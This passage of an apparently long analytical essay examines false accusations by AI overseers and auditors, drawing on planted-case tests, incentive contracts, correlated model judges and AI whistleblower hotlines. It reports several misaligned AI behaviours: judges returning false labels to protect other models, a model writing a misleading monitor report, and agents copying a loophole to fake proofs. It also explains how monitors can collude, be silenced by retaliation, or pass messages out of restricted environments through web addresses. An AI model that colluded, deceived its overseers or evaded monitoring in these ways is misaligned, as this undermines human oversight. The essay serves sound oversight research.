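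Workload may matter even more. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them in some of the papers. It found 18 of 30 errors in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 in batches of eight papers, where it also reported invented errors such as "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and supposed quotations. This was a small student project with one scored run per batch size. The model also had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so it may never have read some of them. It still reported errors in papers it may not have opened, and a test on one paper at a time would not have revealed this.

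The hardest requirement is to keep the overseer from recognising the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested in Anthropic's framing tests. A principal can check for this problem by asking a separate model to sort planted cases from real ones. If that model does much better than chance, the overseer might also be able to tell them apart, and its measured error rates may not apply to its ordinary work.

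### Auditors that search a whole model for flaws

An alignment auditor is an AI agent that questions another model and looks for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Researchers usually test these auditors on models with a planted flaw. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, for example, reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This kind of test measures how often an auditor misses a real flaw, but an auditor that finds something wrong with every model could score just as well.

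*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. The auditor, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then had to make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which happened in 36% of runs with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool. Because every model had a planted flaw and the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, these success rates don't measure how often the auditor would accuse a sound model.

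The experiments show one way an auditor can be misled into a false accusation. One tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time pursuing these confessions. Its success rate fell to 22%. A confession is therefore weak evidence against a model if the auditor's own methods may have produced it.

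The best published test on models without a planted flaw is small. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

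With only two benign models, a perfect result is compatible with a false accusation rate as high as 78%. The automated auditor also did much worse without the human. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and the other two did not score clearly differently from the benign models. A threshold low enough to flag all three would probably have flagged a benign model too.

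Even the benign models misbehaved more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released, and one wrote a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues had a judge model look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, and it found some in the benign models too. It found no clear signs of sabotage in them when asked to look for those instead. Auditors will make fewer false accusations if the principal defines the offence narrowly, but they may miss subtle sabotage.

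### Paying a monitor for correct reports

Planted cases can also give an overseer a reason to check carefully and report honestly. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows when a contract based on such cases can achieve this.

Rahman (2010), an earlier draft of the same paper, introduces the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting the money. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none.

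The general version has a worker and a monitor. The principal secretly tells the worker to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. The monitor can pay a cost c to find out what the worker did. It receives a for reporting "worked" when the instruction was to work, b for reporting "shirked" when the instruction was to shirk, and nothing for an incorrect report. If the worker follows instructions, the monitor can expect

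- μa + (1 − μ)b − c if it checks and reports honestly
- μa if it always reports "worked" without checking
- (1 − μ)b if it always reports "shirked" without checking.

Honest checking is better than both lazy strategies if

a > c/μ and b > c/(1 − μ)

Rahman sets the payments exactly at these limits, which leaves the monitor indifferent between checking and not checking. Higher payments give it a reason to check.

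Suppose checking costs $1 and the principal tells the worker to shirk 10% of the time. The principal must then pay more than $1.11 for a correct report of work and more than $10 for a correct report of shirking. The table shows what happens when the principal pays twice these amounts, $2.22 and $20.

| Monitor's strategy | Average payment | Cost of checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and report honestly | $4 | $1 | $3 |
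| Always report "worked" without checking | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Always report "shirked" without checking | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Check, then always report "shirked" | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Check, then report the opposite | $0 | $1 | −$1 |

A monitor loses money by making a false accusation because the principal already knows what it told the worker to do. If the monitor sees the worker working but reports shirking, it loses $2.22. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, by contrast, the state pays for every report and can punish framing only after discovering it.

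The contract requires the worker to keep the principal's instruction secret from the monitor. If the worker reveals it, the monitor can collect its payment without checking, and both can avoid any effort. Rahman acknowledges that the basic contract does not prevent such collusion. The principal must also be able to commit to the payments. The worker must sometimes shirk, because otherwise the monitor would learn nothing useful by checking and would stop. The principal loses some work to planted shirking, but could replace it with a harmless secret action, such as changing the colour of the worker's socks.

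Rarer planted cases require larger payments. If the worker shirks only 1% of the time, a correct report of shirking has to earn more than $100. The principal can make planted shirking as rare as they like, but only if payments have no limit.

The principal must also be able to detect the monitor's neglect from its reports. For every way the monitor could avoid its work, the principal needs some instruction to the worker that would make the monitor's reports differ from honest ones. Rahman shows that shortcuts that never change the reports are harmless, because a monitor that takes one detects shirking just as well.

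Airports already use a version of this contract when they superimpose images of bombs on the screens of baggage inspectors. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the work of people who check images. A developer could apply the payments to an AI overseer as training rewards, but would have to change them if checking doesn't always reveal the truth. An overseer that still thinks guilt has probability p gains by accusing when

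pb > (1 − p)a

With payments of $2.22 and $20, an overseer should accuse whenever guilt is more than 10% likely, so copying the contract directly could train an uncertain overseer to accuse on weak evidence. If both payments were $20, the threshold would be 50%, and an overseer that could establish the truth would still do best by checking honestly.

### Paid auditors in Gujarat

An experiment with human auditors supports the idea that a principal can improve reports by changing who pays for them and checking some of them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants.

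The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

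The experiment fixed a problem of false passes rather than false accusations. Under the old system, auditors wanted plants to hire them again, so they had a reason to be lenient. The experiment also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so readers cannot tell from the main results how much each contributed.

Repeat inspections, fixed fees and random assignment should also help against an overseer that accuses too readily. Repeat inspections expose false accusations as easily as false passes, provided the principal rechecks both. A fixed fee removes any reward for a particular verdict. Random assignment prevents a team from choosing a lenient overseer for its own model or a harsh one for a rival's. It also makes it possible to compare overseers fairly, because each receives a similar mix of innocent and guilty cases.

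### Second opinions

A principal doesn't know the answer in a real case, but it can ask another overseer and act only if both accuse. If each accuses an innocent system with probability f, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both do so is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

If two overseers each make false accusations in 5% of innocent cases and their errors are independent, both will accuse in 0.25% of innocent cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 2.6%.

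In the earlier example, 16% of the monitor's accusations were true. Requiring a second, equally accurate and fully independent monitor to agree would raise this to 78%. If the two monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, for both false accusations and misses, the figure would be 26%. Requiring agreement would also increase the miss rate from 5% to 9.8% with independent monitors and to 7.4% with correlated ones.

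Correlations this high are realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The formula for groups of similar cases also gives the number of independent judges that a panel is equivalent to. The three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and found that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost always have been right. The 21 judges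 in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.6.

These studies may overstate the correlation somewhat. If a reference answer is wrong, all the judges that give the right answer appear to make the same error. Kohli used sentences on which people often disagreed, so some shared errors may have been reasonable readings. False accusations of misconduct are also a different kind of error, and may be more or less correlated. A principal can measure the correlation between overseers' false accusations directly by planting innocent cases. In 3,000 such cases, two overseers that each falsely accuse 5% of the time would both accuse in about 8 cases if their errors were independent, but in about 79 if the correlation were 0.5.

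Choosing overseers from different companies may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* reports a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07, but the smaller judges were right just 66% of the time, so they would add many errors.

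A program can be a better second opinion than another model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports an experiment on faulty datasets in which a program that checked data against its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and a model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so each caught some faults that the other missed. The model also flagged 2.9% of the clean items, while the program flagged none.

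Second opinions increase false accusations if the principal acts whenever any overseer objects. In the same paper, one reading by an auditor caught 11% of faulty programs. Eight readings together caught 30%, but 16% of the correct programs were also flagged at least once. Twenty readings by three families of auditor raised these figures to 48% and 36%.

### What the second overseer should see

A second overseer is less independent if it knows what the first one concluded. Arslan examined faulty episodes in which none of the supply-chain agents had named the true source of the fault. In one set of these episodes, the auditor found the source 4% of the time, while guessing at random among the five possible steps would have found it 20% of the time. The auditor mostly repeated the agents' suspicions and so blamed the wrong step.

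Arslan then deleted the line that named the suspected step from each report but kept all the observations. The auditor's success rate rose to 45%. But when an agent had named the right step, the deletion lowered the rate from 71% to 56%. Hiding the first overseer's conclusion is therefore most useful when that conclusion is often wrong, as it will be when misconduct is rare.

An overseer's earlier reviews can also influence its later ones. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) describes an AI system that attempts unsolved mathematical problems. One model writes a proof and a critic reviews each draft. The critic normally remembers its earlier reviews, but the system clears its memory every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier reviews accepts a proof, a new critic without that memory must also accept it.

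On one contest problem, the critic with a history accepted drafts in seven rounds, but fresh critics rejected all of those drafts. The human referees agreed that the proof was incomplete. Perhaps the critic accepted the drafts because the author had answered its earlier objections. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found similar leniency after an audit and repair, though they tested much simpler problems.

Fresh critics still made errors. On another problem, the critic rejected every draft, although the referees judged the final proof correct apart from minor revisions. A critic also accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a claim the cited works did not support. Clearing the memory removes the influence of earlier rounds but does not fix the model's other weaknesses. The contest had only ten problems, too few to usefully estimate how often these errors occur.

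### Auditors of auditors

If a principal uses one AI model to audit another, it may want a third to audit the auditor, and so on. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows why adding levels may not help. In the paper's model, the first monitor investigates a possible crime, and each later monitor investigates whether the previous one made an accusation without proof. A monitor that finds such an accusation can either expose it or keep quiet in return for payment.

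Suppose monitor 2 discovers that monitor 1 made a baseless accusation. Monitor 1 will pay up to its punishment, P₁, to avoid exposure. Monitor 2's reward for exposing it, R₂, must therefore be at least P₁, or the two will do better by making a deal. But this reward also tempts monitor 2 to accuse monitor 1 without investigating. Suppose monitor 3 always investigates honestly and detects a baseless accusation with probability λ. To deter monitor 2, its expected punishment must be at least as large as its reward:

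λP₂ ≥ R₂

This is a version of the framing condition. Monitor 3's own reward must be at least P₂, or monitor 2 will pay it to keep quiet. It follows that

R₃ ≥ P₂ ≥ R₂/λ

If λ is 80%, rewards must grow by at least 25% at every level. At 25%, they would be about 9 times as large after ten levels and 87 times as large after twenty. Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have an upper limit, no monitor in an endless chain will investigate honestly. Once one monitor's report carries no information, it can't deter the previous monitor from being dishonest, so the failure spreads back to the start of the chain.

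The result assumes that monitors care only about their own gain and can make deals with their neighbours. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically. A principal can try to prevent AI monitors from communicating, but copies of the same model might protect one another without making a deal, as METR's investigators feared their analysts might.

Planted cases can end the chain early because the principal already knows the right verdict, but someone still has to prepare the cases honestly and keep the answers secret. Strulovici makes a similar point about Rahman's contract, which fails if the principal colludes with the worker.

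### Why the number of accusations is not enough

Counting an overseer's accusations takes much less work than auditing it, but very different monitors can produce the same count. In the earlier example, the monitor accused 59 of every 1,000 runs, and most of the accusations were false. A monitor that never accused an innocent run and missed 5% of the guilty ones would make just as many accusations if 6.2% of runs were guilty. A principal who doesn't know the base rate cannot use the count to tell which of these monitors they have.

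Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, show that counts are ambiguous even without false accusations. An inspector catches a share p of offenders, and people are less likely to offend when p is high. The share of the population that the inspector catches is

p × share who offend

Suppose the share of people who offend is 1 − p, where p is the share of offenders an inspector catches. A lax inspector who catches 20% of offenders leaves 80% of people offending, and a strict one who catches 80% leaves 20% offending, so both catch 16% of the population. Buechel and Muehlheusser call the few offenders caught by lax inspectors scapegoats, though they are all guilty. An inspector who invented charges against 16% of an innocent population would report the same number.

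Paying for detections makes the problem worse. If strict and lax inspection earn the same reward, a self-interested inspector will choose lax inspection because it takes less effort. In this example, the number of detections is highest when the inspector catches half of all offenders. No reward based on that number can give him a reason to catch more than half, so at least half of the population will keep offending.

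A fall in accusations can mislead in the same way, because it may reflect better conduct, better concealment or a more lenient overseer. If many runs are randomly assigned to two overseers, and one accuses 8% of its runs while the other accuses 2%, the difference must come mainly from the overseers. The rates still don't show whether the first invents misconduct or the second misses it. Planting innocent runs would help to settle this, because an overseer that accuses 6% of them is inventing misconduct.

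## Rewards, penalties and responses to an accusation

A principal that penalises false accusations must avoid silencing an overseer that honestly suspects misconduct but isn't certain of it.

### When an uncertain overseer should report

Suppose an overseer believes that a run is guilty with probability p. A report earns a reward r unless the principal recognises it as false, which happens to a share q of false reports. The principal then takes back the reward and imposes a penalty F. Silence earns nothing. The overseer can expect a report to earn

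pr + (1 − p)[(1 − q)r − qF]

This is greater than zero when

p > [qF − (1 − q)r] / [q(r + F)]

With a reward of 1, a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of discovery, the fraction is (2 − 0.9) / 2.1, or about 0.52, so the overseer should report only if it is more than 52% sure. Polinsky and Shavell's framing condition is the special case in which p is zero. The table shows how the threshold rises with the penalty if the other two numbers stay the same.

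| Penalty | Belief in guilt needed for a report |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0% |
| 9.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 90% |

A principal who considers a miss 20 times as harmful as a false accusation wants a report on any run with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of guilt. A penalty of 9.5 leads the overseer to report those runs. With a penalty of 20, the overseer doesn't report any run that it gives between a 5% and 52% chance of guilt. If it gives 100 runs a 30% chance each and its estimates are accurate, 30 guilty runs go unreported.

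The penalty is hard to set because the principal seldom knows q exactly. If the principal set the penalty at 9.5 but discovered only 9% of false reports, the overseer would gain slightly, on average, from framing. If the principal discovered 20%, the threshold would be 52% again.

The threshold depends on q and F only through q(r + F), so better detection can replace a bigger penalty. A principal that recognises half of all false reports, instead of a tenth, gets the same 52% threshold with a penalty of 3.2 instead of 20. The overseer is equally willing to report in both cases. A bigger penalty does not help a system that has already been accused, but better detection leaves it much better off, because the principal can clear the systems named in reports it recognises as false.

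A smaller penalty also does less damage when the principal mistakes a true report for a false one. If that happens to a share w of true reports, even an overseer with no doubt at all should report only when

w < r / (r + F)

The limit on the share of true reports that reviewers wrongly reject is 4.8% with a penalty of 20 and 24% with a penalty of 3.2. If reviewers wrongly rejected one true report in 20 (5%), no overseer facing a penalty of 20 would report.

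Detection can also target fabrication specifically. Checking quotations against the log makes an overseer that invents evidence more likely to be caught, without adding any penalty for reporting honest doubts.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A principal can ask for a probability instead of a verdict and choose its own threshold. A scoring rule is a formula that pays the overseer according to how close its stated probability came to the truth. One common rule is

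score = 1 − (y − x)²

where x is the stated probability of guilt, and y is 1 if the run was guilty and 0 if it was innocent. An overseer that believes p loses, on average, p(1 − p) + (x − p)². It can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when x equals p. An overseer that is 30% sure can expect a score of 0.79 if it admits this, 0.70 if it states 0% and 0.43 if it states 90%.

Scoring an overseer on its stated probability of guilt works only if the principal learns the truth regardless of what the overseer stated. Suppose the principal investigates only the runs rated above 50% and treats the rest as innocent. An overseer that is 90% sure a run is guilty can expect a score of 0.91 if it reports honestly. If it states 0% instead, the run is not investigated and the overseer gets a perfect score of 1. To remove this incentive to lie, the principal has to investigate some runs at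 random or add planted cases.

The rule also gives overseers little reward for investigating when misconduct is rare. If 1% of runs involve misconduct, an overseer that reads nothing and always reports a 1% chance of misconduct averages 0.990 points per run. An overseer that always establishes the truth averages 1, so careful work adds less than 0.01 points per run.

An overseer that cares about the effect of its report will distort it. Suppose the overseer believes the probability of wrongdoing is p, and each extra unit of stated probability is worth b to it for reasons other than its score. Its best report is then p + b/2. When b is 0.4, an overseer that believes 30% reports 50%. Multiplying all scores by ten would reduce this distortion from 20 percentage points to 2, provided the overseer responds to the scores at all. Some Claude judges returned false labels to protect other models'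 refusals, which suggests that outside motives of this kind can exist.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction compares two overseers' reports on the same case, so the principal doesn't need to know the truth. In the simplest version, both overseers earn a point if their reports agree.

Suppose that 1% of runs are guilty, and that two independent monitors each misjudge 5% of guilty runs and 5% of innocent runs. When the first monitor detects signs of misconduct, the second will accuse the same run only 19% of the time, because most such signs are false alarms. The first monitor is therefore more likely to agree with the second if it clears the run. Rewarding the monitors only for agreeing teaches both of them never to accuse any run.

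A common fix is to give more points for agreeing on a rare verdict, for example 1 point divided by the share of runs that receive that verdict. These monitors accuse 5.9% of runs, so agreeing on an accusation earns 17 points and agreeing on a clearance earns 1.06. A monitor that sees signs of misconduct now averages 3.3 points for accusing and 0.9 for clearing, while one that sees none averages 0.9 for accusing and 1.0 for clearing. A monitor therefore scores best on average by reporting honestly, as long as the other does too.

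But the two monitors can score higher by coordinating than by being honest. Honest monitors average 1.14 points a run. If both accuse the agent in every run where it opens a password file, and in no others, they always agree and average 2 points, even if opening the file is innocent. Misconduct is hard to see and monitors often disagree about it, so any feature that is easy to see is a better basis for agreement.

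Training can lead both monitors to the same cue even if they don't communicate. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges already share many errors. Peer prediction would reward those errors as though they were insight, so it is probably safest as a supplement to planted cases, which would expose a pair of monitors that always accused the same innocent runs.

### Deposits and inserted errors

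A principal can also require the overseer to risk a deposit with each accusation. Truebit, which Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017, uses deposits to check computations for a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Those computers can't all repeat every large computation, so one participant, the solver, does the work and puts down a deposit. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can challenge it by putting down a deposit too.

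The two sides then compare their calculations at the halfway point, and keep halving the disputed part until they reach the first step on which they disagree. This takes about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion steps. The ledger's computers then run the disputed step, and the losing side forfeits its deposit.

A challenger that makes a false accusation is almost certain to lose, so q is close to 1 and the reporting threshold becomes F / (r + F). A deposit equal to the reward is enough to discourage any challenge that is less than 50% likely to succeed.

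If all solvers are honest, checkers find no wrong answers, lose money on checking and stop, which makes cheating safe. Truebit therefore has solvers deliberately submit wrong answers at random times and pays a jackpot to whoever finds one. If checking costs $1 and one answer in 1,000 contains an inserted error, the jackpot has to exceed $1,000 to make checking worthwhile for a lone checker. The scheme fails if a solver tells a friend which answers are wrong and takes a share of the jackpot.

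A computer cannot settle an accusation about an AI agent's intent by rerunning a single step. If the accuser loses its deposit whenever a dispute stays unresolved, it will stop reporting misconduct that depends on intent, but if it gets the deposit back, it can make unprovable accusations without penalty.

An AI overseer has no money to deposit against a false accusation. The principal could instead give it a limited number of accusations and return one each time reviewers uphold a report. But an overseer that had used them all on honest mistakes could not report the next real offence.

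### Reports that invite retaliation

These payment schemes do not account for what an accused system might do to the overseer. That is reasonable for a monitor that reads finished logs, but not for two agents that review each other's work, because an accused agent can later reject its accuser's work.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses what a principal should do when nobody can verify a report and the accused can punish whoever made it. Anonymity gives the reporter little protection if only one or two others could have known about the misconduct. For example, if two police officers patrol together and one is investigated, that officer knows the other must have made the report.

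In the model, the principal announces how likely it is to intervene after an accusation (σ₁) and after a clearance (σ₀). The agent then decides whether to misbehave and what retaliation to threaten. It never sees the monitor's report, but it sees whether the principal intervenes.

If the principal intervenes whenever the monitor accuses the agent, and never otherwise, the agent can silence the monitor with a threat it never has to carry out. Any intervention would prove that the monitor had accused the agent, so the agent promises severe retaliation if the principal intervenes. The monitor stays silent, no intervention follows, and the principal sees a record with no accusations, as it would if everyone were honest.

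If the principal sometimes intervenes after a clearance, the monitor has plausible deniability, because the agent can no longer tell from an intervention whether the monitor accused it. To keep its threat credible, the agent must sometimes punish a monitor that stayed silent, which lowers the agent's own payoff. Once the ratio σ₁/σ₀ is low enough, silencing the monitor is no longer worthwhile for the agent.

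In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's numerical examples, misconduct raises the agent's payoff by 5. Intervention lowers a guilty agent's payoff by 10 and leaves an innocent agent's unchanged, and each unit of retaliation lowers the agent's payoff by 20. The monitor gains 4 from intervention against a guilty agent if it accused the agent, and 1 if it cleared the agent. Solving their equations for these values shows that a guilty agent will silence the monitor whenever the ratio is above 9.7.

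| Chance of intervention after an accusation | After a clearance | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Misbehaves and silences the monitor |
| 100% | 10.3% | Behaves |
| 50% | 5.2% | Behaves |

The last policy is the best. A 50% chance of losing 10 cancels a gain of 5, and acting on only half of the accusations lets the principal halve σ₀ too. Since the agent behaves and the monitor clears it, σ₀ is also the share of innocent agents that undergo an intervention. This policy therefore deters misconduct while intervening against half as many innocent agents.

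Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe a suggestive case from British accounting. Until 2004, the regulator investigated company accounts only after a complaint, so a company under investigation could suspect its own auditor of complaining. The regulator then began examining 180 to 270 companies a year regardless of complaints, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. European accounting standards were changing at the same time, and the economists say the figures can't establish what caused the rise.

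An earlier draft, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), cites eBay's ratings as an example of silence. Buyers and sellers could retaliate against bad ratings, and 99.1% of feedback was positive.

#### Malicious informants

The best policy in the example depends on the assumption that the monitor dislikes interventions against innocent agents. A malicious monitor benefits from such interventions, and plausible deniability protects its lies just as it protects honest reports.

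In another of the paper's examples, a malicious monitor gains 2 from intervention against an innocent agent, and the agent loses 2. The agent could silence the monitor by threatening 2 units of retaliation. By the earlier equations, this is worthwhile only if σ₁/σ₀ is above 21. Innocent agents can therefore deter false accusations if the principal responds strongly to accusations, but not if it keeps the ratio near 10.

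Malicious monitors also make the number of accusations a misleading measure of misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct a case in which more frequent intervention reduces accusations from 70% of agents to 30%, while actual misconduct rises from zero to 30%. Accusations fall because some monitors stop lying about honest agents. Other agents start to misbehave because the extra interventions harm honest agents, which reduces the benefit of staying honest.

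The principal can still learn something about misconduct by raising both rates in proportion. Suppose it raises them from 25% and 5% to 50% and 10%, keeping the ratio at 5, and the share of agents accused falls from 12% to 5%. At least 7% of agents must then have stopped misbehaving. This holds even if some monitors are malicious, because a monitor facing the same ratio and the same conduct sends the same report. The principal can't learn this from a single pair of rates, because any number of accusations is compatible with any amount of misconduct.

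To make the randomness believable, the monitor can choose privately between two lotteries, one with a 5% chance of triggering an intervention and one with a 50% chance. The principal records only the result, so a leaked file can't prove what the monitor reported.

Muting the response to an accusation deliberately destroys information. Most principals overseeing AI systems can more simply prevent the overseen system from learning who reported it or from acting against the overseer. Muted responses make more sense where agents have to keep working together. Even there, the principal should choose an intervention that does very little harm to an innocent system, such as a closer look at its logs.

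### Choosing a response

An accusation that is too weak to justify a shutdown may still justify reading the log. Suppose a guilty run would do $1,000 of harm and either response would prevent all of it. The principal should use a response when the probability of guilt exceeds c / (c + $1,000), where c is the cost of using that response on an innocent system.

| Response | Cost if the system is innocent | Lowest probability of guilt |
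|---|---|---|
| Read the flagged entries | $10 | 1% |
| Pause the run for review | $100 | 9% |
| Cancel the run and discard its work | $1,000 | 50% |
| Train the system on the accusation | $9,000 | 90% |

The monitor in the earlier example was right in 16% of its accusations, which is enough to justify pausing a run but not cancelling it. Automatic checks on its evidence could raise this to 78%, which is enough to justify cancelling the run but still too low to justify training on the accusation. The dollar figures are invented, and a pause can be very expensive if the agent is running something urgent. But a principal that uses its own figures will usually find that it should not use the same threshold for every response.

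Reversible measures should come first because they give the principal time to learn more. The principal can save a copy of the agent's state, suspend the agent's access to sensitive files and hold back its output, then restore the access and release the output if the accusation fails. Training is much harder to reverse, because a developer who returns to an older copy of the model loses everything the model has learned since. Runs in which the agent was accused should therefore stay out of the training data until someone has reviewed them.

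#### A reply from the accused system

The accused system may know something the overseer overlooked, such as a user's permission in an earlier message. The principal should preserve the logs before asking for a reply, because a guilty system would learn from the question what the principal has noticed and could tamper with them. It is a good idea to put the question to a saved copy of the system that can read the relevant records but can't change anything.

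An accused agent should describe what it did and why before it reads the accusation. A similar sequence stopped Bui's agents from breaking working code in response to mistaken complaints. After reading the accusation, the agent can point to log entries or tests that contradict it.

The principal should give more weight to those items than to a confession or a confident denial.

#### A fresh review and a corrected record

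The reviewer should see the evidence and the reply but not the first overseer's verdict, and should have no memory of the earlier exchange.

Even a good review leaves many errors when misconduct is rare. Suppose it overturns 80% of false accusations and 10% of true ones. It would then uphold 855 true and 990 false accusations out of the monitor's original 5,900, so most upheld accusations would still be false. Severe responses need either better evidence or another independent check.

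When an accusation is rejected, the principal has to find everything that relied on it. It may need to restart the run, remove the verdict from training data, recalculate an evaluation and inform anyone who received the report. Otherwise another overseer may treat the old accusation as evidence in the next case.

Auditors need overturned accusations to measure how often the overseer is wrong, so the record should keep each one together with the finding that overturned it. The principal can then count every error towards the overseer's false accusation rate but reserve large penalties for reports in which the overseer fabricated evidence.

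### Hotlines for AI agents

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) reported on two new hotlines through which AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Neither hotline belongs to the company whose agents are reported, so the people who receive a report may have no logs to check it against.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, created the AI Contact Hotline. The French technology site Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d'autres IA* (2026) explains that it works even for agents with almost no internet access. An agent requests a webpage and encodes its message in the address, which many restricted environments still allow. A second service, Agent Hotline, lets agents with full internet access send a report with a one-line command. It also accepts reports from people and can make reports public.

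Begeek describes the two services without mentioning any check on false reports. On his forum profile, Greenblatt tells people not to use his hotline unless they are AIs, and lists encryption keys that senders can compare with those on the hotline's own page. Comparing the keys helps an agent confirm that its message will reach Greenblatt, but doesn't verify who sent the message or whether it is true.

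A hotline also can't discourage false reports in the way the reporting formula describes. It pays no reward and can't penalise an agent, so whether an agent reports depends on its training, its instructions and any goals it has. A short message in a web address will usually be soft evidence, like the Philadelphia murder tip, and the run that sent it may have ended before anyone can question the agent.

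In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces two unsolicited warnings he received by email, which he calls "vaguely coherent". One sender described itself as an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and offered him a finding about identity checks. The finding could still be true, but a recipient can't easily tell whether such an agent is reporting a problem or looking for a way to earn money.

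According to Begeek, the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine fears that training agents to watch one another will establish bad norms and lead towards an automated surveillance state. He would prefer to show agents examples of friendly cooperation. If he is right, a hotline could do harm even if every report it receives is true.

So far there is more evidence of agents staying silent than of agents raising false alarms. Begeek quotes a member of the AI Village project as saying that only five or six of the thousands of agents in the Hugging Face attack considered raising the alarm, and none did. Some agents did raise the alarm in a Google DeepMind experiment that Begeek also describes. One of 100 agents working on maths problems found a loophole, and others copied it to "solve" 34 very hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by checking the fake proofs, warning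 others and filing complaints. Some used a bug-reporting tool to reach a human.

Those agents had evidence that anyone could check, because a fake proof contains an error. *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives a hypothetical example with similarly good evidence. An agent working on a company's training system finds that its own user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and disabled the alerts. The agent reports this through the company's internal channel without telling the user. The company can compare the report with its own access records and ask whether anyone authorised the change, whereas an outside hotline would have to take the agent's word or contact the company.

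Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a public list of incidents involving AI agents, follows a stricter rule. Each submission needs a retrievable source with a sentence confirming what happened. The registry quarantines anything it can't verify and leaves it out of its counts. A hotline can't require a published source, since it exists to hear about things nobody has published, but it could also quarantine unverified reports. It could privately ask the developer to preserve and check its logs, and withhold the accusation from the public until somebody had confirmed it.
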